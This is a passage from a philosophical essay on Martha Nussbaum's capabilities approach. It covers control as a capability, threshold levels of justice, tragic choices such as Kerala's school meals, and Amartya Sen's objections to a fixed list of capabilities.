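Even the second loan was not perfectly secure, since a long illness could have stopped Vasanti from working and made her fall behind. But she knew what she had to do to keep it, whereas keeping the first loan depended on her brothers' goodwill and their wives' patience. The case also supports Sen's objection to measuring people's advantages by their resources. Vasanti could have the same sewing machine and owe the same sum under either loan, and still have better prospects under the second.

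Wolff and De-Shalit worked with new immigrants in Britain and Israel, and found that security about the future was overwhelmingly important to people's ability to use and enjoy the other capabilities. They mean being secure as well as feeling secure, so a government that deceived its citizens into believing they were safe would not have given them security. Nussbaum says one has to ask how well each capability is protected from "the whims of the market or from power politics". A constitution that is hard to amend helps, but only if people can get to court and have good reason to trust the judges.

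Credit was also fertile for Vasanti, meaning that it promoted her other capabilities. According to Nussbaum, the loan improved her emotional well-being, friendships and self-respect. Credit and property also link the political and material parts of the tenth capability. The Carnegie Council's *The Capabilities Advantage to Promoting Women's Human Rights* (2000) points out that women who can get a loan can speak out, even controversially, without fear of the men in their families. Women who own property can be politically active without worrying that the men will leave them destitute.

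Nussbaum suspects that Wolff and De-Shalit chose the term "fertile functioning" for its alliteration, because they don't make clear whether the functioning or the capability brings the benefits. Her own examples suggest that both can. Vasanti had to take the loan before she could pay off her brothers. But if a woman owns land, her husband may treat her better because she could leave him, even if she never does.

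The opposite of a fertile functioning is a corrosive disadvantage, a deprivation with particularly large effects on the rest of a person's life. Vasanti's corrosive disadvantage was domestic violence, which threatened her health, emotional well-being, relationships and practical reason. Someone who is afraid of her husband every evening can't plan far ahead. For Nussbaum, a government that is short of money may give priority to removing such a disadvantage, just as it may to promoting a fertile capability.

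Vasanti's story can't show that credit is usually fertile, and a loan might well harm a woman whose business fails. Affiliation enabled Vasanti to leave her husband before she had any loan, since she had a family to go to. Credit then helped her stay away without burdening her brothers.

### Could control be architectonic after all?

Nussbaum gives an organizing role to practical reason and affiliation but not to control, even though material control did so much for Vasanti. There are at least three arguments for giving control that role too.

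The simplest argument that control organizes the other capabilities is that a plan is of little use to someone who can't carry it out. Vasanti could have planned a sewing business in great detail while she was still with her husband, but he would have spent the money for the machine on alcohol. This is true, but people need most of the capabilities on the list to carry out their plans. A business also takes health, some education and freedom to walk to the market. Vasanti's need for money is no more reason to think that control organizes the other capabilities than her need for food is to think that nutrition does.

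The argument from security is better. It is hard to plan around an option that may disappear next week. A patient can't arrange her life around a medicine if the clinic may run out of it, and a congregation can't plan its festivals if the police may close the church. So security seems to matter to every capability on the list.

But security isn't the same as control. A pensioner whose pension is protected by the constitution can rely on it for life, even though she has no say in how much it is or who invests it. A market trader who makes all the decisions about her stall may still lose everything in a bad month. Giving people control is often a good way to make their other capabilities secure, as it was for Vasanti, but good laws and reliable judges can also do this. And if security pervades the list, it does so as a quality each capability should have, so the tenth doesn't need an organizing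 role.

The third argument starts from Jessica Begon's proposal, in *Capabilities for All* (2017), to understand every capability as control over some area of life. She objects to Nussbaum's definition of capabilities as opportunities for particular functionings. Bodily integrity, for example, includes opportunities for sexual satisfaction. A celibate monk has these opportunities and declines to use them, but an asexual person, who feels no sexual desire, can't have them. The asexual person therefore seems to lack something that Nussbaum considers necessary for a life worthy of human dignity. Yet many asexual people think their lives are going perfectly well. Begon makes a similar point about autistic people who have trouble imagining another person's situation, an ability that is part of affiliation.

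Offering treatment to those who want it wouldn't meet Begon's objection, because she objects to the reason for the offer, that a life without this functioning falls short, rather than to the offer itself. She calls this "expressive subordination", Nussbaum's own term for publicly ranking some people beneath others.

Begon would therefore replace the opportunity for sexual satisfaction with control over one's sexual life. A religious conservative, a free-love hippy and an asexual person could all want this, whatever they did with it. The change would also affect what people are entitled to. If the capability is hearing, a deaf person is owed a cochlear implant, or at least the offer of one. If it is control over one's sensory experience, she may instead claim an interpreter and an education in a language she can use. On Begon's view, though, people are owed control only in certain central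 areas, so nobody can demand a Stradivarius in place of an operation.

This solution is attractive for sex and the senses, but it suits some other items less well. Most people want to be safe from assault, and would find it odd to call this control over whether anyone assaults them. Begon also concedes that we can identify the important areas only by referring to the valuable things people do in them, but she replies that each area contains many such things and nobody has to value any particular one. This reply seems sufficient for sex, but perhaps not for staying alive.

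Even if Begon is right, it doesn't follow that the tenth capability is architectonic. She treats control as a feature of every capability and gives the tenth no special position. A woman may have full control over her diet, friendships and sexual life in a country where she can't vote or own a house. She would have a great deal of control in Begon's sense but very little in Nussbaum's. Begon's view is closer to the claim that practical reason pervades the list, since both require that people have a choice in every area. That choice concerns one's own life in each area, though, and doesn't necessarily include a share in running the institutions that affect it.

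Breena Holland (2008), in *Justice and the Environment in Nussbaum's "Capabilities Approach"*, proposed treating sustainable ecological capacity as a "meta-capability", because people can't have any of the capabilities on the list unless natural systems keep supplying what they need to live. This is hard to deny, and it is a strong reason for governments to protect those systems. But showing that all the other capabilities depend on something doesn't show that it organizes them as practical reason does. Clean water and a stable climate don't help anyone decide how to divide her time between work and friends.

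It also does not follow that ecological capacity pervades the other capabilities in Nussbaum's sense. Suppose a factory poisons a river upstream of a town. The townspeople may lose their health, and eventually their jobs. Until that happens, the way they eat, play and meet their friends can still be dignified. By contrast, when people are well fed but have no say in their food, something is wrong with the way they are fed even while the food is good. To show that control is architectonic, one would have to find the same kind of fault in the other capabilities of people who have no control over their political and material environment.

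Suppose a foreigner has lived in a country for twenty years, but the law doesn't let her vote or buy land. She rents a flat, teaches at a school, has married a man she chose and has brought up two children in her religion. She has planned her life well with rather little political or material control. Nussbaum could still say that the country treats her unjustly, since each item on the list matters by itself. But the lack of a vote doesn't make her marriage or her religious life less worthy of her dignity.

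The result is less clear for someone with no control at all, such as a wife who can't own anything, take a job or speak in public. She may be unable to plan anything without her husband's approval. But starvation can also make planning impossible, so her case shows how much practical reason depends on control without showing that control organizes the other capabilities.

Counting control as architectonic would also place heavy demands on a just society. If every capability had to include a say in one's political and material environment, people might be entitled to a share in running the hospital that treats them, the theater they go to and perhaps the bakery where they buy bread. Some socialists and cooperative members would welcome this. Nussbaum's list requires less. The hospital must respect its patients' choices and privacy, and patients must be able to take part in the political choices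 that govern their lives, but they need not have a share in running the hospital.

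## The threshold every citizen must reach

Nussbaum uses a threshold to define how much of each of the ten capabilities a citizen can demand. A person below that level in any capability lacks basic justice. Nussbaum wants the threshold to be "ample", and she holds that justice requires every citizen to be above it in all ten areas.

Reaching the threshold is necessary for justice but may not be enough. Nussbaum calls her theory partial because it takes no stand on most inequalities among people above the line. Someone could accept her minimum and add Rawls's rule that inequalities must benefit the worst off, or demand strict equality. Drydyk (2021), in *Healthy enough?*, notes that philosophers often class her as an advocate of sufficiency, the view that everyone must have enough. Some advocates of sufficiency think that equality doesn't matter at all, but Nussbaum thinks that a few capabilities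 require it.

### Why a high total is not enough

Suppose we could score health, play and bodily integrity from 0 to 10, with a threshold of 5 on each. Ana scores 9, 9 and 2. She has excellent doctors and long holidays, but her husband beats her and the police won't come. Ben scores 6 on all three. Ana's total is 20 and Ben's is 18, so a government that went by totals would consider her better off. On the threshold view, only Ana has suffered an injustice, because her score for bodily integrity is below 5.

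Raising Ana's health to 10 would increase her total but leave the injustice unchanged. Scores of 7, 6 and 6 would reduce her total to 19 but put her above the threshold in every capability.

The scores make the view look more exact than it is. Nussbaum doesn't score capabilities, and she thinks they are incommensurable, meaning that there is no common unit in which to add them up. Applying the threshold only requires judging whether a person has reached it for each capability. Because capabilities are incommensurable, none can substitute for another, though one may help to produce another. Education could make Ana safer by helping her find a job and leave her husband, but it couldn't compensate her for being unsafe.

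Nussbaum also refuses to add up benefits across people. A utilitarian can object to slavery only if it lowers total or average welfare, and she finds this a fragile reason. One person doesn't gain opportunities just because somebody else does. So a government may not take away a citizen's freedom of religion to make the country richer, though Nussbaum allows that it may have to suspend some entitlements in an emergency.

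How much people would pay for something does not determine whether it is an entitlement. Nussbaum thinks that justice requires the right to vote but not the right to ride a motorcycle without a helmet, even though some motorcyclists would pay a good deal to ride without one. Many citizens would pay little for the right to vote, and some would want to be paid to go to the polls.

The legal scholar Mark Stein argues that incommensurability can't support these judgments. If we couldn't compare Ana's safety with other people's holidays, we would have no reason to put her safety first. In *Nussbaum: A Utilitarian Critique* (Stein, 2009), he points out that Nussbaum compares goods on opposite sides of the threshold and ranks those below it higher. He seems to be right, but Nussbaum can accept the point. Incommensurability explains why longer holidays don't compensate Ana. Her safety comes first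 because she is entitled to it, which is a separate claim.

### Tragic choices and Kerala's school meals

Sometimes a government can't bring everyone above the threshold for every capability. Nussbaum's main example is poor parents in Gujarat who keep their children out of school because the family needs the children's wages to survive. The children then fall below the threshold for education, but the family might go hungry if they went to school.

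*The Costs of Tragedy* (Nussbaum, 2000) distinguishes two questions about a choice. The "obvious question" is what to do, and the "tragic question" is whether any of the options is free from serious wrongdoing. When two central capabilities conflict, every option involves serious wrongdoing.

An economist who weighs costs against benefits may answer the obvious question well, and will record the lost schooling as a cost. Nussbaum adds that nobody in a fully just society would have to bear this cost. This is true even when one option is clearly the best. In Aeschylus's *Seven against Thebes*, Eteocles chooses to kill his brother because the alternative is the destruction of the whole city. Nussbaum thinks the alternative was clearly worse, but that killing his brother was still a horrible wrong. She uses the play to correct Sen, who associates tragic choices with cases where we can't rank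 the options.

The tragic question is useful even if it doesn't change what anyone should do today, because the answer can give people a reason to change the options available later. An official who has found the best trade-off between wages and schooling may think the job is done. Seeing that this trade-off still wrongs a child gives the official a reason to look for an arrangement in which parents don't have to choose.

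The Indian state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a nutritious midday meal that was worth more to families than the wages their children lost by attending school. In *Aspiration and the Capabilities List* (2015), Nussbaum credits Tamil Nadu with pioneering the meal and says that Kerala adopted it. From 2001, the Supreme Court of India ordered schools throughout the country to serve a midday meal, with guidelines on calories and protein.

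Nussbaum says that Kerala's school lunch program nearly eliminated illiteracy in the state. This probably gives the program too much credit, since school lunches don't teach older adults to read. But her argument depends only on the more modest claim that a fairly poor state removed a conflict that had looked unavoidable. Richer countries have such conflicts too. Some American welfare rules require a single mother to work full-time even when she can't get good care for her child, and public child care could remove the conflict.

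Other conflicts are harder to remove. If two patients need a liver and the hospital has one, a better donation system may help future patients, but some shortage will probably remain. Stein quotes Nussbaum's claim in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that when the list and thresholds are well designed, a conflict between capabilities is a sign that "society has gone wrong somewhere". He replies that such conflicts exist in every country, because some people won't live to a normal age however much anyone spends on them. Nussbaum's 2011 claim is easier to defend, because she says only that there will "usually" be some way to work toward a future without the conflict.

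Nussbaum wants governments that can't yet get people above the threshold to at least move them closer to it. A country that can't afford secondary school for everyone can still give all children equal access to primary school.

### Equal votes but not equal houses

For some capabilities, Nussbaum thinks that people don't have enough unless they have as much as everyone else. Giving women half as many votes as men, for example, would be an insult to them whatever they could do with those votes.

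Nussbaum may demand equal voting rights partly because a vote's worth depends on how many votes others have. Doubling everyone's votes would give nobody more influence. But this can't be the whole explanation, because she also demands equal religious liberty, and one person's freedom to worship doesn't usually shrink when someone else has more.

Her legal example, in *Constitutions and Capabilities* (Nussbaum, 2007), is Adell Sherbert, a Seventh-day Adventist and longtime worker at a South Carolina textile factory, which fired her for refusing to work on Saturdays, her day of worship. She couldn't find similar work that left Saturdays free, and the state denied her unemployment compensation on the ground that she had turned down "suitable work". In 1963 the United States Supreme Court ruled in Sherbert's favor.

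Members of the majority religion could go to church on Sunday without risking their jobs, but Sherbert could not do the same on Saturday. The Court treated this inequality as part of the violation of her religious liberty. Nussbaum observes that it might instead have found that she already had ample liberty, since nobody had closed her church or stopped her from praying.

Nussbaum thinks that decent, ample housing may be enough, even if it is unequal, and that insisting on houses of equal value would attach too much importance to possessions. To decide which capabilities require equality, she asks whether inequality would affect people's equal dignity as citizens in the public realm. Having only half a vote would, but a man with a small, sound house can still attend a town meeting as the equal of his richer neighbor. If the small houses all go to members of one race, however, the inequality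 is unjust even when every house is adequate, because she never allows a government to provide a minimum in a way that subordinates a group.

Education falls in between. Nussbaum cites Justice Thurgood Marshall's argument, in a case about Texas public schools, that very unequal schooling is unfair even if every child's schooling meets some minimum. She concludes that adequate education may require equality or something close to it.

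This test is sensible but hard to apply to large differences in wealth. Owning a house twice the size of a neighbor's does little to the neighbor's standing as a citizen, but a fortune can buy political influence, as Nussbaum implicitly accepts when she worries about campaign donations. So although she asks only for adequacy in material things, her demand for political equality may indirectly limit inequalities of wealth, or at least what rich people may do with their money.

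### Who sets the level

Nussbaum leaves the exact thresholds to each nation. Its constitution, or its basic principles if it has no written constitution, identifies the entitlements. Courts interpret them, and legislatures pass the statutes and provide the money. Judges can't add an entitlement, such as a right to housing, just because they approve of it. The constitution must include it, or there must be a persuasive argument that some other right implies it.

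The proper division of labor between courts and legislatures depends on the country. Where few people can read, highly educated judges may understand little of ordinary citizens' lives, which is a reason to give courts less power. Where religious groups are in conflict, judges with lifetime appointments may protect minorities better than politicians do. Nussbaum insists only that the core entitlements be safe from the whims of a majority.

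A nation can set its thresholds too high or too low. Thresholds that no country could meet would produce tragic conflicts everywhere that ingenuity couldn't resolve, while thresholds that every country met easily would fall short of what dignity requires. Nussbaum recommends a level that is "aspirational but not utopian". According to Nussbaum, India made schooling an enforceable constitutional right in 2010, while many of its schools were still in miserable condition. She approves because Kerala and Tamil Nadu had already come close to enrolling every child in elementary school.

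West (2003), in *Human Capabilities and Human Authorities*, called *Women and Human Development* "a frankly utopian text" and objected that it paid little attention to how governments without enough resources could protect their citizens' capabilities. The school meals are a partial answer, but they don't help a country that can't pay for them. Nussbaum thinks richer countries have a moral duty to help poorer ones. By 2015 she was more cautious about how they should do it, because she had come to doubt that foreign aid often works and didn't want it to bypass a country's own democratic process.

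Nussbaum admitted in 2015 that no nation fully meets the demands of her list. The threshold is therefore less useful for separating just countries from unjust ones, since every country falls short of it, but it can still show what each one has failed to provide.

Nations have limited discretion in setting the threshold. According to Stein, Nussbaum holds that a country which offers free education only up to the age of twelve has failed, whatever its traditions. She has narrowed this discretion over time. She used to defend Germany's ban on anti-Semitic speech as suited to its history, though she thought the same ban would be wrong in the United States. Then Hindu nationalists in India campaigned against Wendy Doniger's book *The Hindus*, and Nussbaum concluded that people would abuse such appeals to history to suppress controversial speech. She now favors nearly the same high threshold for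 speech, religion and association everywhere.

A reviewer of *Creating Capabilities* in *Public Discourse* complains that Nussbaum neither specifies the thresholds nor argues for the principle behind them. Leaving the levels to nations answers the first complaint only if nations have some basis for choosing them. Otherwise the threshold looks arbitrary. A girl who leaves school at fifteen may fall just below it while her cousin who leaves at sixteen falls just above, and it is hard to believe that one year makes the difference between injustice and justice.

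The purpose of a capability limits where its threshold can go. This defends the threshold better than a comparison with the lines every legal system draws, such as the voting age, because people who accept a voting age of eighteen don't usually think that basic justice begins on that birthday. Nussbaum wants schooling to prepare people to take part in political debate and to get the kinds of jobs that exist. The elementary education that Adam Smith admired in Scotland would leave someone today unable to get most work. These purposes can rule out leaving school at ten, but they don't determine whether the age should be fifteen or sixteen. A legislature may settle that by a vote, as long as nobody thinks justice requires the exact age it picks.

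### Does a good life need all ten?

The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that Nussbaum's list is longer than a good life needs. A concert pianist might love her work, her family and her friends, but live in a vast city without parks and have no real opportunity to spend time with animals or plants. She would fall below the threshold for the eighth capability, yet it would be odd to tell her that her life isn't worthy of human dignity.

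Nussbaum often replies to worries about her list by saying that people needn't use their capabilities. This doesn't help here, because the pianist lacks the opportunity itself. A better reply is that the list concerns what citizens may demand of their government, not what each of them needs to live well. A woman without a vote may also have a splendid life, but her country still treats her as less than a full citizen.

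That reply is convincing about votes but less so about parks, since nobody has insulted the pianist. Nussbaum could add that a government can't know in advance what each person will need. The pianist's neighbor may be miserable without a garden, and the pianist may want one when she retires. This is a good reason to provide parks for everyone, but it doesn't show that the pianist is suffering an injustice now.

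The length of the list matters especially because all ten capabilities are required, so every extra item is another way to fall short. Nussbaum has revised her list before, and she could drop an item if the argument for it failed. She also thinks ten items are few and leave people plenty of room for whatever else they value.

### Small shortfalls and bottomless needs

The threshold can also give small shortfalls too much importance. Using the invented scores again, suppose a government can either raise one person's score for play from 4.9 to 5.1 or raise a million people's scores for every capability from 6 to 9. If people below the threshold always come first, the government must help the one person. Stein reads Nussbaum as giving such people absolute priority, which he considers unacceptably extreme.

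In the passage he quotes from *The Costs of Tragedy*, she is slightly more careful. She says there is "an extremely strong case" for rejecting any option that violates an entitlement, and that it is hard to see why anyone would keep such an option unless the threshold levels were too high. She can therefore reply to the example that if sacrificing so much for 0.2 points of play seems absurd, the nation has probably set the threshold for play too high and should lower it.

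Lowering the threshold works less well for life and health. Some patients will die young whatever anyone does, but another doctor, hospital or research project might always give them slightly more time. A government could spend unlimited amounts of money on them without bringing them up to the threshold. Stein calls these "insatiable entitlements", and says that a single threshold for everyone would have to be ridiculously low to avoid them. Nussbaum has also refused to set lower thresholds for people with disabilities, because governments would use the lower thresholds as an excuse.

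Nussbaum could reply with the distinction she draws in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* between being healthy, which depends partly on luck, and having access to the social bases of health, which a just society can distribute equally. A country can specify which treatments everyone must be able to get, at a finite cost. Stein objects that the social bases include money, and that society could always spend more. It could, but a threshold for access is supposed to determine how much is enough. His stronger objection is that guaranteeing a certain level of care sets the threshold by what people receive rather than what they can do, and so turns a capability back into a resource. Nussbaum may have to accept this for incurable illness.

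She is in more trouble when several people are below the threshold and a government can't help them all. Stein imagines four people who will die before a normal age, and a choice among three ways of helping:

| Who gets help | Years short of a normal life without help | Years gained with help |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 |
| B | 50 | 5 |
| C and D | 2 each | 2 each |

Helping A adds the most years of life, helping B favors the person who is worst off, and helping C and D brings the most people up to the threshold. Stein complains that Nussbaum gives no rule for choosing among these options, and quotes her statement that what to do when a nation can't secure everything is "a purely practical question", not one of justice.

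He is surely right that who gets a scarce organ or a place in a treatment program is a question of justice. He also notices that Nussbaum's recommendations tend to favor whatever does the most good. She supports expensive individual help for disabled children in rich countries, but universal primary education in poor ones. Still, the lack of a rule makes her theory incomplete rather than inconsistent, since her threshold could be combined with any of the three rules. Whichever rule a government used, asking the tragic question would remind it that the people it passed over still had a claim.

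### When nobody falls below the line

Suppose a new tax law lowers most people's capability scores from 9 to 6 and raises those of the president's friends to 10. Nobody falls below the threshold of 5, but the law seems unfair. Nussbaum's theory appears to give no grounds for objecting to it.

The objection is partly mistaken. If the law mainly burdened women or one religious group, or gave the president's friends more political influence, Nussbaum could condemn it even if no one fell below a minimum threshold.

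Inequality above the threshold can also push people below it. Axelsen and Nielsen, in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, argue that having less than others may lower a person's freedom in absolute terms. When most people in a town buy cars, for example, the bus company may close its routes. A woman who can't afford a car then has trouble getting to work, though she owns as much as she did before. Nussbaum's threshold for education can likewise rise because employers expect more schooling than they used to.

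These replies don't cover a law that discriminates against nobody, doesn't affect political equality and pushes no one below the threshold. Nussbaum leaves such cases to ordinary politics or to some further principle of justice, which is what she means by calling her theory partial. Stein objects that the further principle would never apply, since some citizens will always be below the threshold. That would follow if every decision took something from those citizens. But a government may also have to choose between two tax laws that would leave them equally well off, and it could then use a principle of fairness without delaying help to them.

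## Why Sen refuses to fix a list

Before a government can bring citizens up to a threshold in each central capability, somebody has to decide which capabilities are central. Nussbaum lists ten. Sen thinks no philosopher should settle the matter for every society and every purpose. He wants people to choose and weigh capabilities through public reasoning, meaning open, informed discussion where claims about what is valuable must withstand criticism.

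### The lists he uses and the list he rejects

Sen often makes lists himself. The basic capabilities he named in 1979 ranged from moving about to taking part in the social life of the community. Ten years later, the economist Mahbub ul Haq asked him to help design an index that would describe development better than gross national product. Their Human Development Index covers only length of life, education and purchasing power. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2005) defends it as a very minimal list for a particular job, measuring a basic quality of life from the statistics available. He even calls Nussbaum's list "extremely useful" for stating minimal rights against deprivation.

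Sen objects to a single list that theorists draw up without public discussion and that nobody may change afterwards. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason*, Sen (2004) compares making such a list to building a mausoleum. Any capability left off would get zero weight in every evaluation, whatever its purpose and however people were living at the time.

Fixing a list would be a mistake partly because people use lists of capabilities for different purposes. The Human Development Index leaves out freedom of speech, which is reasonable in a rough index of basic living conditions but would be alarming in a constitution.

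Social conditions also change. Sen thinks it was reasonable, when India became independent in 1947, to concentrate on elementary education and basic health and not to worry too much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. By 2005, the internet had made access to the web a very important capability for all Indians, which a list fixed in 1947 would have left out.

Even when conditions stay the same, people can learn what matters through discussion. Sen credits feminist economists with drawing attention to freedoms that others had barely recognized, such as freedom from fixed family roles and from being belittled in everyday speech. Women had lacked these freedoms for centuries. A theorist writing a final list in 1900 might still have omitted them, because so few people had described their absence as a loss of freedom.

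For Sen, a claim's standing depends on whether it could survive unobstructed discussion among people with enough information, not on whether most people in a country believe it. If a repressive government ignores a human right, that is no evidence against the right, because people there have not been free to argue about it. He also wants the discussion to cross borders. He takes from Adam Smith the idea that we can judge our own moral feelings only by looking at them from a certain distance, as other people might. Foreigners may therefore have something useful to say about the stoning of adulterous women in Afghanistan under the Taliban, and about the death penalty in the United States.

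### Weighing food against shelter

People who agree on a list of capabilities still have to decide how much each one matters. Sen rejects strict ranking as a way to avoid this question. In a strict ranking, the smallest gain in a higher capability outweighs any loss in a lower one. Nourishment may deserve priority when people are dying of hunger, but shelter may deserve more weight when they are well fed and have no protection from the weather.

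Suppose a town can pay for only one of two programs. Program X would give the town's poorest residents a score of 6 for nourishment and 3 for shelter, and program Y would give them 4 and 6. If nourishment has a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and shelter has a weight of 1 − w, then X scores 6w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 3w and Y scores 4w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − 2w. X scores higher only if w is above 0.6.

| Weight on nourishment | Score of X | Score of Y | Better option |
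|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 | Y |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 4.8 | Equal |
| 0.65 | 4.95 | 4.7 | X |
| 0.7 | 5.1 | 4.6 | X |
| 0.8 | 5.4 | 4.4 | X |

The residents don't have to agree on an exact weight. If debate convinces everyone that w lies between 0.65 and 0.8, they should choose X. A nurse might help them reach that agreement by reporting that half the children in the school are underweight, persuading people who had put shelter first. If the residents can only narrow w to between 0.4 and 0.7, the ranking of X and Y stays open.

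Even then they can rule out some options. An option Z that scored 3 for nourishment and 2 for shelter would be worse than both X and Y on both counts, so it would rank below them whatever weights the town chose. The town would have a partial ranking, with Z at the bottom and no order between X and Y.

The example also shows why omitting a capability is a strong step. Leaving shelter off the list amounts to setting w at 1, so X wins by 6 to 4 even if people are freezing. Strict priority for nourishment is nearly as bad, because an option that scored 6.1 for nourishment and nothing for shelter would beat X.

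The sum is too simple because it counts a point of nourishment the same whether people are starving or nearly well fed. Sen says whoever makes the judgment must consider how far people already have each capability. The weights are therefore best understood as specific to this town in this year.

Sen regards the need to set weights openly as an advantage of his approach. He rightly points out that economists who measure people's advantage by income also use weights, namely market prices, without having to defend them. But an incomplete ranking is a bigger problem for the town council than for a scholar comparing living standards, because the council has to spend the money on something. The council can vote on what to do, but the vote wouldn't establish which option is better.

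Nussbaum would start from the threshold instead. If the threshold were 4 for both nourishment and shelter, she would favor Y whatever the weights, because X leaves people below it for shelter. If it were 5, each option would leave people below it in one respect, and the choice would be tragic.

### Nussbaum's reply

Nussbaum had already criticized Sen's position in 2003, in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*. Her main target was his book *Development as Freedom* (1999), in which he speaks of "the perspective of freedom" as if freedom were one general good and capabilities were instances of it. Nussbaum doubts that promoting freedom in general is a coherent aim. A factory's freedom to pollute limits its neighbors' freedom to enjoy clean air, and nobody is free to do anything unless something stops other people from interfering. So a government that wants to promote freedom has to specify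 whose freedom to promote and what they should be free to do.

At a conference in Bielefeld in 2001, Sen told Nussbaum that freedom is always good in itself, though people can use it badly. He compared it to male strength, which is good even though some men use it to beat women. Nussbaum was not satisfied, because she considers some freedoms unjust by definition. The freedom to rape one's wife without penalty has no good use, and neither does an employer's freedom to discriminate by race. Other freedoms, such as the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet, are merely trivial.

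Nussbaum clearly has the stronger argument here, but Sen can give up the claim that all freedom is good without giving up his method. He usually writes about what people have reason to value, and a public discussion could conclude that nobody has reason to value a freedom to rape. Nussbaum's objection shows that someone has to sort freedoms into central, trivial and bad ones, but not that a philosopher should do it.

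Nussbaum defends a philosopher's list by considering the alternative of letting each nation justify its own. She asks whether a nation that sees no case for educating girls would be right not to educate them. Sen has spent much of his career criticizing societies for how they treat women, and he has never accepted local approval as an excuse. Nussbaum also points out that moral reformers are often right long before most people agree with them. Gandhi and Martin Luther King Jr. took part in public debate by making demands that their opponents rejected, and a philosopher can do the same by proposing a list.

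Nussbaum adds several features to prevent the list from closing the debate. The list is open to revision, and each nation decides how to specify the abstract items on it. She also separates justifying the list from putting it into practice. She thinks there are good reasons for every nation to adopt it, but she would allow military or economic sanctions only in grave cases involving crimes against humanity. In a passage Crocker quotes, she says capabilities theory "would be a prescription for tyranny if it bypassed the nation".

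Nussbaum argues that supporting a short list requires less of citizens than supporting Sen's general praise of freedom. A Roman Catholic who values obedience to her Church can support ten particular capabilities for political purposes. She may find it harder to support a state that treats freedom as good in general, since this seems to imply that her own way of life is second best. Nussbaum was not sure whether Sen would accept this argument, which depends on Rawls's political liberalism.

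### How much they still disagree about

Nussbaum says that she and Sen are both "in effect, making a list" and need only discuss what goes on it. In 1995 Crocker compared the capabilities that each had discussed and found 12 that they shared, 13 that were only Nussbaum's and one that was only Sen's. David Clark, who included a later book by Sen, found eight more that were only Sen's. Crocker now considers such counts misleading, because Nussbaum prescribes her items while Sen gives his as examples. He is right about that difference, but the counts still suggest that the two agree about much of what matters in a human life. Sen expects some basic capabilities to appear on every society's list.

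Sen's objection to a list "fixed forever" also doesn't apply to Nussbaum's, which she had called open-ended two years earlier. She revised it after talking with women's groups in India, which supports Sen's claim that people learn from discussion which capabilities matter, but also shows that someone can publish a list and keep learning.

The argument about zero weight depends on what the list is for. If the list only states what a constitution must guarantee, voters can still value a capability that isn't on it, and the legislature can still fund it. But in 2003 Nussbaum also offered the list for comparing quality of life in different countries. Sen's objection is stronger there, because a comparison limited to ten items would ignore everything else.

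Internet access is a less convincing example against Nussbaum than it first appears. Her list doesn't mention the internet, but it includes education, political speech and the right to seek work on equal terms. Indians who can't get online may lack all three if others in the country can. So she could respond to the new technology by changing how a nation specifies these items, without changing the list.

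The drawback of this defense is that the more new cases an abstract item can cover, the less the list settles in advance, and the more depends on the citizens and judges who apply it. Sen had the opposite worry in 1993, when he wrote that a list like Nussbaum's might be "tremendously over specified". As Crocker notes, he didn't say which items he had in mind.

Nussbaum and Sen still disagree about what follows when a good public discussion rejects an item on the list. The citizens of a country with a free press, excellent schools and high election turnout might decide, after years of debate, that the state has no duty to give anyone the opportunity to play. Nussbaum would say that the citizens have made a mistake and that their country falls short of justice in this respect. Sen would not think that a theorist's list could establish this. To challenge the decision, he would have to reopen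 the discussion, for example by criticizing the citizens' reasons or asking what people elsewhere think of them.

Sen and Nussbaum are closer on countries that have had no free discussion. Sen has to judge which claims would survive if people there could speak freely. He can't find this out by counting votes, so he has to consider the arguments himself, much as Nussbaum does when she defends an item on her list.

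### What public reasoning takes for granted

Critics of Sen have argued that his method requires some capabilities before any discussion begins. Crocker (2006), in *Sen and Deliberative Democracy*, quotes Sen's account of democracy, which goes well beyond majority rule to include the protection of liberties, free discussion and uncensored news. Sen and Drèze also want the most disadvantaged people to take part. To participate, people must be able to understand the issue, form a judgment and revise it, and speak without fear. Their participation must have some chance of affecting the result.

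These abilities and opportunities correspond closely to parts of Nussbaum's list. Understanding the issue requires the education she includes under senses, imagination and thought. Forming and revising a judgment about what is valuable is very like practical reason. Speaking and having some influence belong to political control over one's environment, and people who face constant humiliation when they speak also lack part of what she calls affiliation.

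Sen can't leave everything to public reasoning. Suppose a majority decides, after a free and fair debate, to ban all further criticism of the government. Nobody could test that conclusion afterwards, and later decisions would lack the authority that Sen gives to open discussion. He therefore has a reason to protect free speech and participation whatever a particular debate concludes, which in effect gives him a short list of his own.

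Sen could reply that he treats these capabilities as conditions of the method and makes no claim about how much they contribute to a good life. A jury has to hear the evidence before its verdict counts, but this doesn't make hearing evidence one of the great goods of human life. The reply is correct as far as it goes, but Sen doesn't really need it, because he has never been neutral about political participation. In a passage Crocker quotes, he calls exclusion from the political life of one's community "a major deprivation". He also holds that a theory of justice must consider the fairness of procedures separately from capabilities, which gives him a further reason to protect basic liberties.

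Sen could also argue that the conditions for public reasoning, such as free speech, can withstand public debate. People who discuss free speech freely will probably find good arguments for it. This shows that his view is consistent, though it won't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust open discussion.

The argument from presuppositions supports only part of Nussbaum's list. A country can hold an excellent debate without parks, and perhaps with little play. The argument also doesn't establish practical reason in her full sense, which includes planning one's own life. A monk who lets his abbot plan his whole life can still use the judgment that public reasoning requires, for example by arguing very well about the water supply at town meetings. Material control is connected to public reasoning less directly. People can form opinions without owning property, but a tenant whose landlord can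 evict him at will may keep his opinions to himself.

Political participation therefore has a larger role in Sen's theory than in Nussbaum's. Nussbaum treats it as part of one capability among ten, with practical reason and affiliation organizing the others. In Sen's theory, citizens also use it to decide which other capabilities count and how much. Sen doesn't call participation architectonic, but the term comes closer to fitting it in his theory than in hers.

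In *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, Jansson (2016) argues that Sen is a perfectionist, a philosopher who bases politics on an ideal of the good life, although Sen has said that theorists should not do this. Sen distrusts adaptive preferences, and he thinks that people's position can also mislead them, as someone on earth may think that the sun and moon are the same size. His remedy for both problems is for people to examine their values in dialogue with others who live differently. According to Jansson, this remedy assumes that it is good for people to be independent and self-critical, whether or not they want to be.

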